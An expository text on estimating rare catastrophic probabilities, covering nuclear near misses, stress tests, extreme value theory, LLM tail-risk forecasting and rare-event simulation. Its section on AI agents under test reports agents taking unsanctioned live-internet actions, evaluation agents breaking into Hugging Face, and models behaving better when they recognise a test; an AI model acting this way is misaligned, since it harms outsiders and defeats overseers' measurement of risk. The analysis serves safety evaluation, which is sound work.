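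A guardrail's operators could apply the same idea by having the world model estimate the probability of each step towards a chlorine overdose, then comparing its estimates for the common steps, such as a corrupted setting or a failed sensor, with the records. This would reveal a large error in the estimated probability that a sensor fails, but not a mistaken assumption that the sensors fail independently, unless the records included occasions when both failed together.

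## Near misses and stress tests

If both chlorine sensors failed but the operator still caught the overdose, that would be a near miss. Near misses happen more often than the disasters they resemble, and they show how safeguards fail together in practice. The reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study recommended in 1978 that NRC analyse them. NRC set up a programme to do so in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

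### How close a reactor came

The NRC defines a precursor as an event or fault that gave a reactor at least a one in a million chance of core damage. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains two ways to calculate that chance. One applies when an accident had begun, for example because a plant lost its outside power. Analysts take the plant's fault trees and event trees, set the failure probability to 1 for everything that failed, and keep the usual failure rate for everything that worked. The result is the conditional probability of core damage, meaning the chance that the event would have ended in core damage given what had already gone wrong.

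If a part was broken but no accident began, analysts calculate how much the fault added to the risk while it lasted. Suppose a plant's usual risk of core damage is one in 100,000 per year, and a broken pump raises it to five in 100,000. Three months without the pump add one in 100,000 to the risk, which is enough for the fault to count as a precursor.

The highest chance of core damage on NRC's list is 40%, for the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry. The next is 30%, for an event at the Rancho Seco plant in California in March 1978. Instruments lost power, and operators acted too late because a false reading showed enough water in a steam generator. The list also includes a relief valve that stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, 18 months before a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. NRC puts the chance of core damage at Davis-Besse at 0.1%.

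Such figures can test an estimate before any accident has happened. The Reactor Safety Study's rate implied 0.02 core melts in the first 400 reactor-years. If that rate was right, the chances that each near miss in that period would become a melt should have added up to about 0.02 on average. Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco alone add up to 0.7. With an average of 0.02, a total of 0.7 or more had at most a 3% chance of occurring (0.02 divided by 0.7). The near misses were therefore evidence against the Study's rate while the record still contained no core melt. But NRC did not publish its first major report on precursors until 1982, and the argument fails if its figures for the two events are far too high.

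Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 precursors, or near misses, at US nuclear plants from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk, so a falling number of near misses is weak evidence that the danger is falling.

### A storm in Iowa

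On 10 August 2020, a windstorm with gusts of more than 100 miles an hour damaged all six power lines to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down, and two emergency diesel generators ran the safety systems until outside power returned about 25 hours later. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, so operators let the water bypass the strainer.

In NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021), analysts set the probability of losing outside power to 1, treated the strainer as clogged, and assumed that nobody could restore outside power in the first 12 hours. They left the generators at their usual failure rates, although both had worked. Their average estimate of the chance of core damage was 0.08%. About a third of that came from the most likely route, in which both generators fail and then both high-pressure cooling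 systems fail. NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* rates the event as high in comparative risk, even though the emergency systems kept working and inspectors found no violations.

The analysts then changed some of their assumptions to see how much the result moved.

| Assumption | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.08% |
| No help from portable pumps and generators | 0.78% |
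| Operators five times as likely to make mistakes with that equipment | 0.19% |
| Operators five times less likely to make mistakes with it | 0.06% |
| Generator with unstrained water twice as likely to stop running | 0.15% |

Portable equipment makes the largest difference, and NRC had little data about it. The analysts assumed that it fails three times as often as permanent equipment, and they used placeholder figures for operators' mistakes. Their 90% range for the main estimate was 0.01% to 0.2%. The result without portable equipment is almost four times the top of that range, because the range covers uncertainty about the model's numbers but not the choice of what to include in the model.

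### Replaying past events

Insurers have a similar method for hazards that have no fault tree. Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, describes it in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (2017). The analyst takes a past event and asks what small change would have made it a disaster and how likely that change was. Superstorm Sandy, for example, reached Boston at low tide in October 2012. At high tide, it could have flooded up to 6% of the city.

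The missing step in the Boston case is easy to model. High tides there are about 12.4 hours apart, so a storm surge that peaks at a random time has roughly a one in four chance of peaking within an hour and a half of high tide. In other cases the missing step is much less certain. The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat had not erupted since 1630, but it had periods of unrest in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s. Woo treats these as possible failed eruptions and multiplies their frequency by the chance that a period of unrest leads to an eruption, which gives an eruption probability of about 1% per year. With three periods of unrest in a century, this implies that about one in three would end in an eruption. The volcano erupted in 1995 and destroyed the island's capital two years later.

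Dividing one eruption by the 365 years since 1630 would have given about 0.3% per year, so Woo's figure looks better in hindsight. But if the rate had been 1% throughout, the chance of 365 years without an eruption would have been less than 3%. Either the volcano had become more active or one in three was too high. Woo also chose this example after the eruption, which creates the same problem as judging earthquake forecasts only after earthquakes. A fair test would include volcanoes that had similar unrest but did not erupt.

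Replays can also exaggerate a risk if they consider only how things could have been worse. Woo says that the wind that drove a 1991 wildfire in the hills above Oakland, California, had a few percent chance of lasting another half day, which would have greatly increased the damage. To estimate the average loss from such fires, an analyst would also have to include the chance that the wind would drop sooner.

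Both methods depend on someone's model of the steps that did not happen. Suppose an AI agent's installation at the waterworks sets a dangerous chlorine dose and the automatic shut-off stops the pump. If the sensors and the operator are independent, the chance that this event would have become a catastrophe is one in 10 million, too low to be a precursor by NRC's standard. If the sensors share causes of failure and the operator relies on them, the chance is one in 10,000. The near miss doesn't show which assumption is right, because the sensors worked. Models can also leave out whole hazards. Most of NRC's plant models do not include fires or floods that start inside the plant, although the most dangerous event on the list was a fire, so analysts have to judge those hazards separately.

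### Tests under severe conditions

In a stress test, the tester chooses a severe scenario, such as a fall in house prices, and works out what would happen to a bank. The result applies only to that scenario, and the test doesn't estimate how likely the scenario is.

A failed stress test is much more informative than a passed one. If a bank would collapse in a recession that occurs once in a hundred years, its chance of collapse is at least 1% per year, and an estimate of one in a million is wrong. The tester needs only a rough lower limit on how often the recession occurs. If the bank survives the test, it could still collapse in a worse recession or a different kind of crisis, and the test puts no limit on the chance of either.

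Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of the US mortgage market, passed such a test for six years before they failed. Their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, required each company to hold enough capital to survive ten years of severe conditions. When the test came into use in 2002, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies exceeded the requirement in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008, the government declared them insolvent and took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

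In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) recreated the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which caused most of the losses. The supervisor had estimated its model of defaults from mortgages issued between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending practices changed. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted four to five times as often as the model predicted. Frame and colleagues found that updating the model regularly and adding data such as borrowers' credit scores would have revealed a shortage of capital a year earlier. The model was cumbersome to change because the law required the supervisor to publish all of it.

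The scenario was also too mild. It assumed that house prices would fall by 11% from their peak, while the actual fall was 18%. It also had prices rising for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are at increasing risk of default. With the real fall in prices and the updated model, the test would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006, almost two years before the companies failed. The test also ignored future business, so it could not show the risk from the loans of 2007 and 2008, which did the most damage.

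Frame and colleagues add that a stress test can still be good even if its scenario is milder than reality, because guarding against every possible crisis could cost more than it is worth. That seems right, but the outdated model was still a fault, since it gave wrong answers even for the scenario the supervisor had chosen. The claim of "effectively zero" risk was also unsupported, because it needed an estimate of how likely worse conditions were, which a stress test cannot provide.

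### AI agents under test

Tests of AI agents often resemble stress tests, because testers remove protections or give the agent unusual opportunities to do harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported in August 2026 that in 122 test runs with some safeguards switched off, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 (8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%).

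This result would refute any claim that such actions are extremely rare under those conditions. If the true rate were one in a million per run, the chance of seeing even one such action in 122 runs would be about one in 8,000. If none had occurred in the 122 runs, the rule of three would have shown only that the rate was probably below 2.5%.

The rate in ordinary use depends on how often agents work under conditions like those in the test. If one ordinary task in 10,000 resembles the test, those tasks alone would produce about eight unsanctioned actions per million tasks. If only one in 10 million does, they would produce fewer than one per 100 million. The test runs don't measure how common such tasks are. An unsanctioned action may also do little damage, so estimating the probability of catastrophe from this rate requires modeling the steps between the action and a catastrophe, as with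 any other near miss.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The incident shows that such evaluations can harm outsiders. But the 700 agents are not independent pieces of evidence, because they communicated with one another, and the share that joined is not the chance that an evaluation leads to a break-in. Estimating that chance would require a count of similar evaluations, including the uneventful ones.

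A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the situations it doesn't recognise as tests. The testers will measure a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate in ordinary use. More tests of the same kind will make the estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. Tests can also overstate the rate, if a model attacks a computer because it identifies the computer as part of an exercise but would not attack a real one.

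Testers can compare runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. This comparison misses cases in which the model recognises a test without writing that down. Testers can also make tests more realistic, for example by giving agents access to the real internet, but then an agent that fails can harm people outside the test.

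## Extrapolating from observed extremes to larger ones

When a hazard can be measured by size, even uneventful years provide useful data. For example, statisticians can use the highest water level from each year to estimate the chance of a level higher than any yet observed. This method, called extreme value theory, helps engineers decide how high to build sea walls. AI researchers have recently used it to predict how badly a model will behave after release.

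### Three shapes for the largest value

Averages of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution under fairly general conditions, and a similar rule applies to largest values. The highest water level in ten years is the largest of ten yearly maxima. So if the distribution of the largest value settles into a fixed shape as the number of values grows, the largest of ten such maxima must have the same shape, apart from a shift and a change of scale. Mathematicians proved in the first half of the twentieth century that only three families of distribution have this property.

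In the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding a level falls roughly exponentially as the level rises. In the Fréchet family it falls more slowly, so the tail is heavy. In the Weibull family there is an upper limit that no value can exceed. The generalised extreme value distribution combines all three in one formula:

P(yearly maximum ≤ *x*) = exp{−[1 + *ξ*(*x* − *μ*)/*σ*]^(−1/*ξ*)}.

Here *μ* sets the location, *σ* the scale and *ξ* the shape. A positive *ξ* gives a heavy tail, and a negative *ξ* gives an upper limit at *μ* − *σ*/*ξ*. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*σ*)).

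Engineers often express the result as a return period. If the yearly maximum has a 1% chance of exceeding some level, that level has a return period of 100 years. The name is misleading, because the level has a 26% chance of being exceeded at least once in 30 years.

Using only yearly maxima wastes data, since the second-worst storm of one year may be worse than the worst of another. Analysts can instead use every value above a cutoff. If the cutoff is high enough, the amounts by which values exceed it approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution with shape *ξ* and scale *σ*. The chance that such a value exceeds the cutoff by more than *y* is then close to (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*), or e^(−*y*/*σ*) when *ξ* is zero. The distribution of yearly maxima has the same shape *ξ*, but its scale can differ.

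### Fifty bad days at the waterworks

Suppose the waterworks has recorded its highest chlorine level each day for 5,000 days, or about 14 years. The level was above a cutoff of 2 milligrams per litre on 50 of those days, or 1%. The fitted scale is 0.1, and the operators want the chance of a level above 4, which is 20 scale units beyond the cutoff. The estimate depends almost entirely on the shape.

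| Shape | Chance per day of exceeding 4 mg/l | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Zero (the limit is 3 mg/l) | Never |
| 0 | 2 in 100 billion | 130 million years |
| 0.1 | 1.7 in 10 million | 16,000 years |
| 0.15 | 1 in a million | 2,800 years |
| 0.3 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 180 years |

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of the estimated shape as about (1 + *ξ*)/√*n*, where *n* is the number of values above the cutoff. With 50 values and an estimate of zero, the 95% interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.28. A level of 4 is impossible if the shape is −0.28, and has a chance of 1.2 in 100,000 per day if it is 0.28. A harm threshold of one in a million lies between these probabilities, so the data can't show whether the plant meets it. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 1,500 values above the cutoff, or more than 400 years of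 records.

The calculation also assumes that the 50 values are independent. If they came from ten episodes of five days each, there are closer to ten independent observations, so analysts usually keep only the highest value from each episode. They also have to choose the cutoff. A low cutoff includes ordinary days that may not follow the formula, while a high one leaves too little data.

Zhou scored the toxicity of text from language models to test how easily these estimates mislead. In a pilot with 100 values above the cutoff, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the shape parameter from 0.69 to 0.97, and the pilot's results passed a standard test of fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

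The fitted tail shape also depended on the scale of measurement. The toxicity scores could not exceed 1, and many of the worst were just below that limit. Fits to the raw scores gave shape parameters of about 0.9 to 1.2, which suggests very heavy tails. When Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the shape parameters fell to between −0.18 and zero.

### Dutch sea walls

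In January 1953, a storm surge in the Netherlands killed 1,836 people. *Optimization of multiple storm surge risk mitigation strategies for an Island City* (2018) recounts that the government set up the Delta Commission, which turned to the mathematician David van Dantzig. The defences of central Holland were to withstand a water level with a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year.

Van Dantzig's 1956 analysis used 49 yearly maxima, according to *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections* (2017). The design level was therefore about 200 times rarer than anything his record could be expected to contain. He plotted how often the sea had exceeded each height on a logarithmic scale, where a tail with a shape parameter of zero forms a straight line. The 2017 study repeated the analysis with 137 years of data and the generalised extreme value distribution, which still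 required extrapolating by a factor of more than 70.

An invented example shows how much the shape matters at that distance. If yearly maxima have a location of 2 metres and a scale of 0.3, shapes of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 put the 100-year level at 3.1, 3.4 and 3.8 metres, and the 10,000-year level at 3.8, 4.8 and 6.5 metres. A century of yearly maxima leaves an uncertainty of about ±0.13 around a shape of zero, which is too wide to distinguish the three. The decades since 1953 without a comparable disaster don't distinguish them either, because by the rule of three they show only that the yearly chance is probably below about 4%.

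Hydrologists can reduce the extrapolation by separating the tide from the surge that the weather adds. Tides are predictable centuries ahead, so only the surge needs a fitted tail. *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022) explains that early methods instead modelled the observed level directly, although it combines the two. It also notes that nuclear regulators require accurate estimates of the sea level that has a one in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year.

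### A heatwave above the limit

In late June 2021, a heatwave in western North America broke temperature records by large margins. The town of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C, and Lucarini (2023) attributes over 1,000 deaths directly to the heatwave.

Distributions fitted to extreme temperatures usually have a negative shape parameter, which implies a highest possible temperature. If a weather station's distribution has a location of 35 °C, a scale of 2 °C and a shape of −0.25, for example, the limit is 43 °C. *Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023) describes two early studies that fitted such distributions to data from before 2021. In both, the limit was lower than the hottest temperatures observed in the 2021 heatwave, so the fitted models had given it a probability of zero.

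One of the two studies then added the 2021 temperatures to the data and concluded that the event would have been virtually impossible without climate change. The other found that adding them made the distribution fit badly at many stations. A distribution fitted to data that include the heatwave has to give it a probability above zero, so the fit can't show whether the method would have warned of the heatwave beforehand.

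The physical causes were familiar, but some were exceptionally strong. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) lists record air pressure patterns and temperatures several kilometres up, along with near-peak midsummer sunshine. Zhang and colleagues add that condensation over the Pacific had warmed the air days earlier. Weather forecasters, who simulate these processes, predicted the heatwave several days ahead.

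Climate models can also produce such events. Eos' *Characteristics of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave* summarises work by McKinnon and Simpson, who found that similar heatwaves occurred, though rarely, in a large set of simulations. Zhang and colleagues report a return period of about 100,000 years for these heatwaves.

Zhang and colleagues argued that the earlier studies had used the station records poorly. One had averaged temperatures over a fixed rectangle, and the other had treated each station separately, although a single heatwave affects many stations. Their model combined records from 438 stations from 1950 to 2020. It accounted for greenhouse gases, drought, El Niño, urban growth and the tendency of nearby stations to have extremes at the same time. Its median estimates of the limits exceeded more than 96% of the 2021 station highs.

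This is an improvement, but a temperature below the limit can still have a tiny estimated probability. As with Woo's volcano on Montserrat, the researchers chose their test case after the event.

The rarity of a heatwave also depends on the area over which one measures it, so the reference class problem arises again. Malinina and Gillett (2024), in *The 2021 heatwave was less rare in Western Canada than previously thought*, criticised earlier studies for using arbitrarily defined rectangles as their regions.

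### Floods with more than one cause

Suppose snowmelt floods a river every spring, and the yearly peak flows from snowmelt follow a Gumbel distribution with a location of 1,000 cubic metres per second and a scale of 100. A hurricane also floods the river about once in 50 years, and half of those floods exceed 2,000. A 40-year record has a 45% chance of containing no hurricane flood. Fitting a Gumbel distribution to such a record would give a yearly chance of exceeding 2,000 of about one in 22,000, but the true chance is about one in 100.

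Hydrologists call this a mixed population. If they know the causes, they can fit a distribution to each kind of flood and combine the results. If snowmelt floods and hurricane floods are independent, the chance that no flood in a year exceeds a given level is the product of the chances that each kind stays below it. Hydrologists can also use hurricane data from neighbouring rivers. But if a dam upstream has never failed, there may be no comparable floods to use, and engineers have to estimate the chance of a breach by other means, such as a fault tree.

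The extrapolation rests on several premises, and a novel mechanism does not affect them all equally.

| Premise | How analysts can test it | Effect of a novel mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Past values came from one stable process | Look for trends and sudden changes | The record can still look stable |
| Values are nearly independent | Look for clusters | None |
| Values above the cutoff already follow the limiting shape | Test the fit at several cutoffs | False if the mechanism could always have acted but never did |
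| There are enough values above the cutoff | Calculate the interval for the shape | The interval leaves the mechanism out |
| Future values will come from the same process | Wait for new data | False if the mechanism is new |

If the dam has stood for a century, a dam break has always been part of the river's true distribution, but the observed tail contains only snowmelt floods. If engineers finished the dam last year, the process that produces floods has changed. In both cases the fit can pass every test on the old data even though the theorem's conditions no longer hold. Similarly, 5,000 days of chlorine readings at the waterworks can't be used to estimate the chance that new software misreads the units and multiplies the dose by ten.

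### Dragon kings, wars and epidemics

The physicist Didier Sornette, who co-wrote the study of nuclear accident costs discussed earlier, uses the name "dragon kings" for events too large to fit the pattern of the smaller ones. One of his examples is Paris, which is much bigger than other French cities would suggest. He argues that special mechanisms such as self-reinforcing growth produce these outliers, and that people can sometimes predict them.

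When a distribution has a heavy tail, a single outlier is weak evidence that a special mechanism produced it. If the chance of exceeding a size *K* falls in proportion to 1/*K*, the largest value will be at least ten times the second largest in one sample out of ten. Predicting a dragon king, an outlier that does come from a special mechanism, also requires knowing which process to watch.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb applied extreme value theory to deaths in wars and epidemics. They found tails so heavy that the estimated shape parameter exceeds 1, which implies an infinite average number of deaths. Because deaths cannot exceed the world's population, they transformed the data to account for this limit. Their resulting average death toll for the largest wars was considerably higher than the historical average. They also found no trend in the time between major wars, and concluded that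 the decades without a world war do not show that the danger has fallen.

This conclusion challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that violence has declined over history. Pinker had answered an earlier version of the criticism by saying that he described a past decline and did not rule out a catastrophic war. Both positions can be right, because violence can fall while a small and poorly known chance of an enormous war remains.

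Cirillo and Taleb's epidemic study used 72 epidemics going back to 429 BC. The physicist Álvaro Corral reanalysed the data in 2021 and found that a lognormal distribution fits them as well as a generalised Pareto does. The lognormal's tail eventually falls faster than any generalised Pareto tail with a positive shape parameter, so the two distributions can give similar probabilities for epidemics of the sizes on record but very different ones for an epidemic that kills a billion people.

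Neither dispute resolves how to handle novel mechanisms. The historical wars include no full-scale nuclear exchange, and none of the 72 epidemics involved a pathogen engineered to spread. A heavy-tailed fit will still give such death tolls some probability, but that estimate is based on past wars and epidemics, so it does not reflect how likely anyone is to use nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens.

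### Forecasting what a language model will do

Developers may test a language model on thousands of queries and then release it to users who send billions. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety rules) that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) turn this into an extreme value problem. A query either produces a harmful answer or doesn't, but its probability of producing one, which they call the elicitation probability, varies continuously. Two queries that produced no harmful answer in testing might have probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the test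 to the logarithm of how rare each one is, and extend the line to the number of queries expected after release. Using a straight line assumes that the scores have a shape parameter of zero.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a probability of e^(−16), or about one in 9 million, of eliciting a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of e^(−8), or about one in 3,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries. If that pattern continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 should elicit a failure 1.8% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 14% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each could easily show no failures.

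Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a lognormal distribution to all the data.

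If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these errors were between one very small probability and another. Underestimates matter because they give developers false confidence. The new method underestimated 34% of the time, and the lognormal method 72% of the time.

The researchers never forecast for a release more than a thousand times larger than the test, because they had to run the larger set to check the forecast. They suggest that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation, which seems too optimistic. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line by a factor of a million, and over that range a curve too slight to see in the test can become a large error. They also assumed that queries after release come from the same distribution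 as the test queries, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability of any harmful answer instead of the probability of fixed sentences. Their forecasts for unseen queries were accurate, but the unseen set was only 2.3 times larger than the test set, so the forecasts required little extrapolation. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can make a query far more dangerous, in one case raising a model's chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%. A test that lacks such wording could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

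In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found this kind of underestimate on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

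They traced the errors to random noise, a tail that curves away from the straight line, and rare kinds of input that the test set lacks. With ten points, noise tends to make forecasts too high. Curvature can make them too high or too low. A missing kind of input makes them too low, as unrecorded hurricanes do in the river example. In one experiment, prompts from a specially optimised attack made up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none, while a release set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one.

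Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. In the experiment with a model that had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. But the training needed examples of the rare attacks, and they tested the result only on the kinds of task used in training, so there is no evidence that the method would help with an attack nobody has thought of.

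Another option is to avoid extrapolating. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent conversations with a new model in place of the old one and counting the bad responses. For 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were about ten times greater. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Testers can find rarer failures by searching for them, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this doesn't measure how often they occur.

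## Estimating tiny probabilities by simulation

Engineers can run a computer model of a system far more often than the system itself will ever run. The simplest method, plain simulation, is to run the model many times with random inputs and count the accidents. This works badly for small probabilities, so statisticians have developed methods that steer the simulation towards accidents and then correct the result for the steering. The correction lets these methods estimate how often accidents occur, which a simple search for accidents does not do.

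### Plain simulation

If an accident has probability *p* and engineers make *N* independent runs, the share of runs that end in the accident typically misses *p* by a relative error of

√((1 − *p*)/(*pN*)).

With 10,000 runs and a true probability of one in a million, the relative standard error is 1,000%. The estimate is nearly always zero, and when it isn't, it is at least a hundred times too high. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 million runs, which would contain about 100 accidents. If each run takes a second, one processor would need more than three years to complete them.

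### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, engineers draw the inputs from a different distribution, under which the accident is common, and give each accident a weight that corrects for this. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of an outcome *x* in the original model and *Q*(*x*) is its probability in the altered one, the estimate is

(1/*N*) × the sum of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) over all runs that end in the accident.

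In importance sampling, an accident that the altered model makes 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of an accident. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) explains that plain simulation averages many zeros and very few ones, whereas a large share of the values averaged in importance sampling are small positive numbers.

Suppose the error in a chlorine pump's dose follows a normal distribution, and an accident happens if the error is more than five standard deviations above the average. The probability is about 2.9 in 10 million. To estimate it by simulation, an engineer can draw from a normal distribution with the same spread but centred five standard deviations higher, so that about half the draws are accidents. An accident *x* standard deviations above the original average gets a weight of e^(12.5 − 5*x*), which is 3.7 millionths at *x* = 5 and 0.025 millionths at *x* = 6. Other draws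 count as zero, and the average over all draws is the estimate. With 1,000 draws, its relative error is about 7.5%. Plain simulation would need about 600 million draws for the same accuracy.

| Centre of the draws | Share of draws beyond five | Relative error with 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain simulation) | 1 in 3.5 million | 5,900% |
| 5 | 50% | 7.5% |
| 10 | Nearly all | 3,500% |

The last row shows that producing more accidents does not always improve the estimate. About 93% of the accident's probability lies between 5 and 5.5, but a draw from a distribution centred on ten falls there about once in 320,000 draws. Nearly every set of 1,000 draws would miss that region, so the estimate would be far too low.

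### Missed routes

Suppose that an underdose is also dangerous, because it lets bacteria through, and that it causes an accident at 4.5 standard deviations below the average. The total probability of an accident is now about 3.7 in a million. An engineer who knows only about overdoses and draws from the distribution centred on five will still get an estimate of about 0.29 in a million, with an apparent error of 7.5%. That estimate is about 13 times too low. It is also below the harm threshold of one in a million, while the true probability is above it.

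In theory the method is still unbiased, meaning its average over endless repetitions would be correct. But the missing probability comes from draws that occur about once in 10²¹ tries and have enormous weights. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) points out that a poorly chosen distribution can produce many accidents with moderate weights before any draw reaches the most probable part of the event, which can make the error estimate seem reliable.

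*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can happen for a normal variable when both very high and very low values are dangerous, and shows it in an example with two separate regions of failure. A common automatic method for choosing the altered distribution found only one of the regions when it was restricted to a single normal distribution. Its estimates were about 50% too low, while its apparent error was mostly below 5%. The method did well when it could use a mixture of two normal distributions.

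Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that engineers often don't need to find every route. If one route accounts for most of the probability, missing the others changes the answer only a little, and finding them all may be impossible. In an example with images of handwritten digits, a week of computing found 100 routes and still missed some, but the largest accounted for about 80% of the total probability. In another example, two routes were equally likely and the researchers deliberately sampled around only one. For the smallest probability, this gave an estimate of 0.94 in 10 million with a margin of 0.06, about half the 1.9 in 10 million that the better method gave.

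An error of a factor of two would matter little for many decisions. But the argument depends on engineers having found the most probable route, and Bai and colleagues can guarantee this only where they know the mathematical form of the problem. In the pump example, the engineer missed the more probable route. Bai and colleagues also present their approach as a complement to the stricter standard, which they recommend where finding all the routes is feasible.

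### Multilevel splitting

Another method keeps the model's probabilities unchanged and simulates the path to the accident in stages. Suppose engineers simulate the chlorine level at the waterworks over one day, and the accident is a level above 4 milligrams per litre. They choose ten increasing levels, ending at 4, so that a run that has reached one level has a 25% chance of reaching the next. They start 1,000 runs, and about 250 reach the first level. They discard the rest and copy the successful runs until there are 1,000 again. Each copy continues from the point where its original crossed the level, with new random events from then on. They repeat this for every level, then multiply together the share of runs that succeeded at each one. If all ten shares are 0.25, the estimate is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million.

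The relative error for one level is √(0.75/(0.25 × 1,000)), or about 5.5%. The squared errors add up over the ten levels, so the error for the whole estimate is about 17%. Plain simulation with the same 10,000 runs would produce no accidents 99% of the time. It would need about 35 million runs to match that 17% error.

The 17% figure is idealized because it assumes that the runs at each level are independent. Copies of the same run start out identical, so if the 1,000 runs at the eighth level all descend from three runs at the second, they may have explored only three ways of reaching the eighth. In Arief and colleagues' example with two regions of failure, splitting gave estimates 30–40% too low.

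Engineers also rarely know in advance where to put the levels. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) describes versions that choose the levels during the simulation, for example by setting each one at the value that the best quarter of the current runs have reached. One of these is called subset simulation.

### Measuring closeness to the event

Splitting needs a number that shows how close a run is to the accident, and the chlorine level is a good one if overdoses build up gradually. But suppose the software misreads the units in one run out of 100,000 and immediately multiplies the dose by ten. The level is normal until the jump, so copying the runs with the highest levels doesn't make the mistake more likely. A simulation that starts with 1,000 runs will probably not include the mistake, so the estimate will cover only the gradual overdoses.

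Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, measured how much this choice matters for week-long summer heatwaves in France and the US Midwest. Their climate model was simple enough to run 50,000 times directly, which gave them a reference to check against. In each test of splitting, they started 400 simulations in early July, then repeatedly copied the promising ones and stopped others.

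The usual measure of closeness is the current temperature in the region, which works well for whole hot summers but is a poor guide to a heatwave several weeks away. Estimates made with it wrongly levelled off at return periods of about 100 years, as if heatwaves could not get any hotter. Lancelin and colleagues replaced it with forecasts from an AI weather model trained on 100 simulated years, and copied the runs with the most promising forecasts. The estimates then agreed with the 50,000 direct runs up to return periods of 50,000 years, while 400 plain runs were accurate only to about 50 years. For a heatwave expected once in 10,000 years, the method was more than 100 times as efficient as plain simulation by most of their measures. For France, however, the gain in precision was only about tenfold for the rarest events.

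Extreme value distributions fitted to sets of 400 plain runs gave ranges that contained the right answer but were up to four times as wide.

The AI weather model was much faster than the climate model, so Lancelin and colleagues also ran it 50,000 times by itself. Its estimates were wrong even for heatwaves with return periods of decades. It was good enough to steer the climate model's simulation but not to replace it. Its errors mostly make the estimate less precise when it only steers, but they directly distort the estimated probability when it also produces the outcomes.

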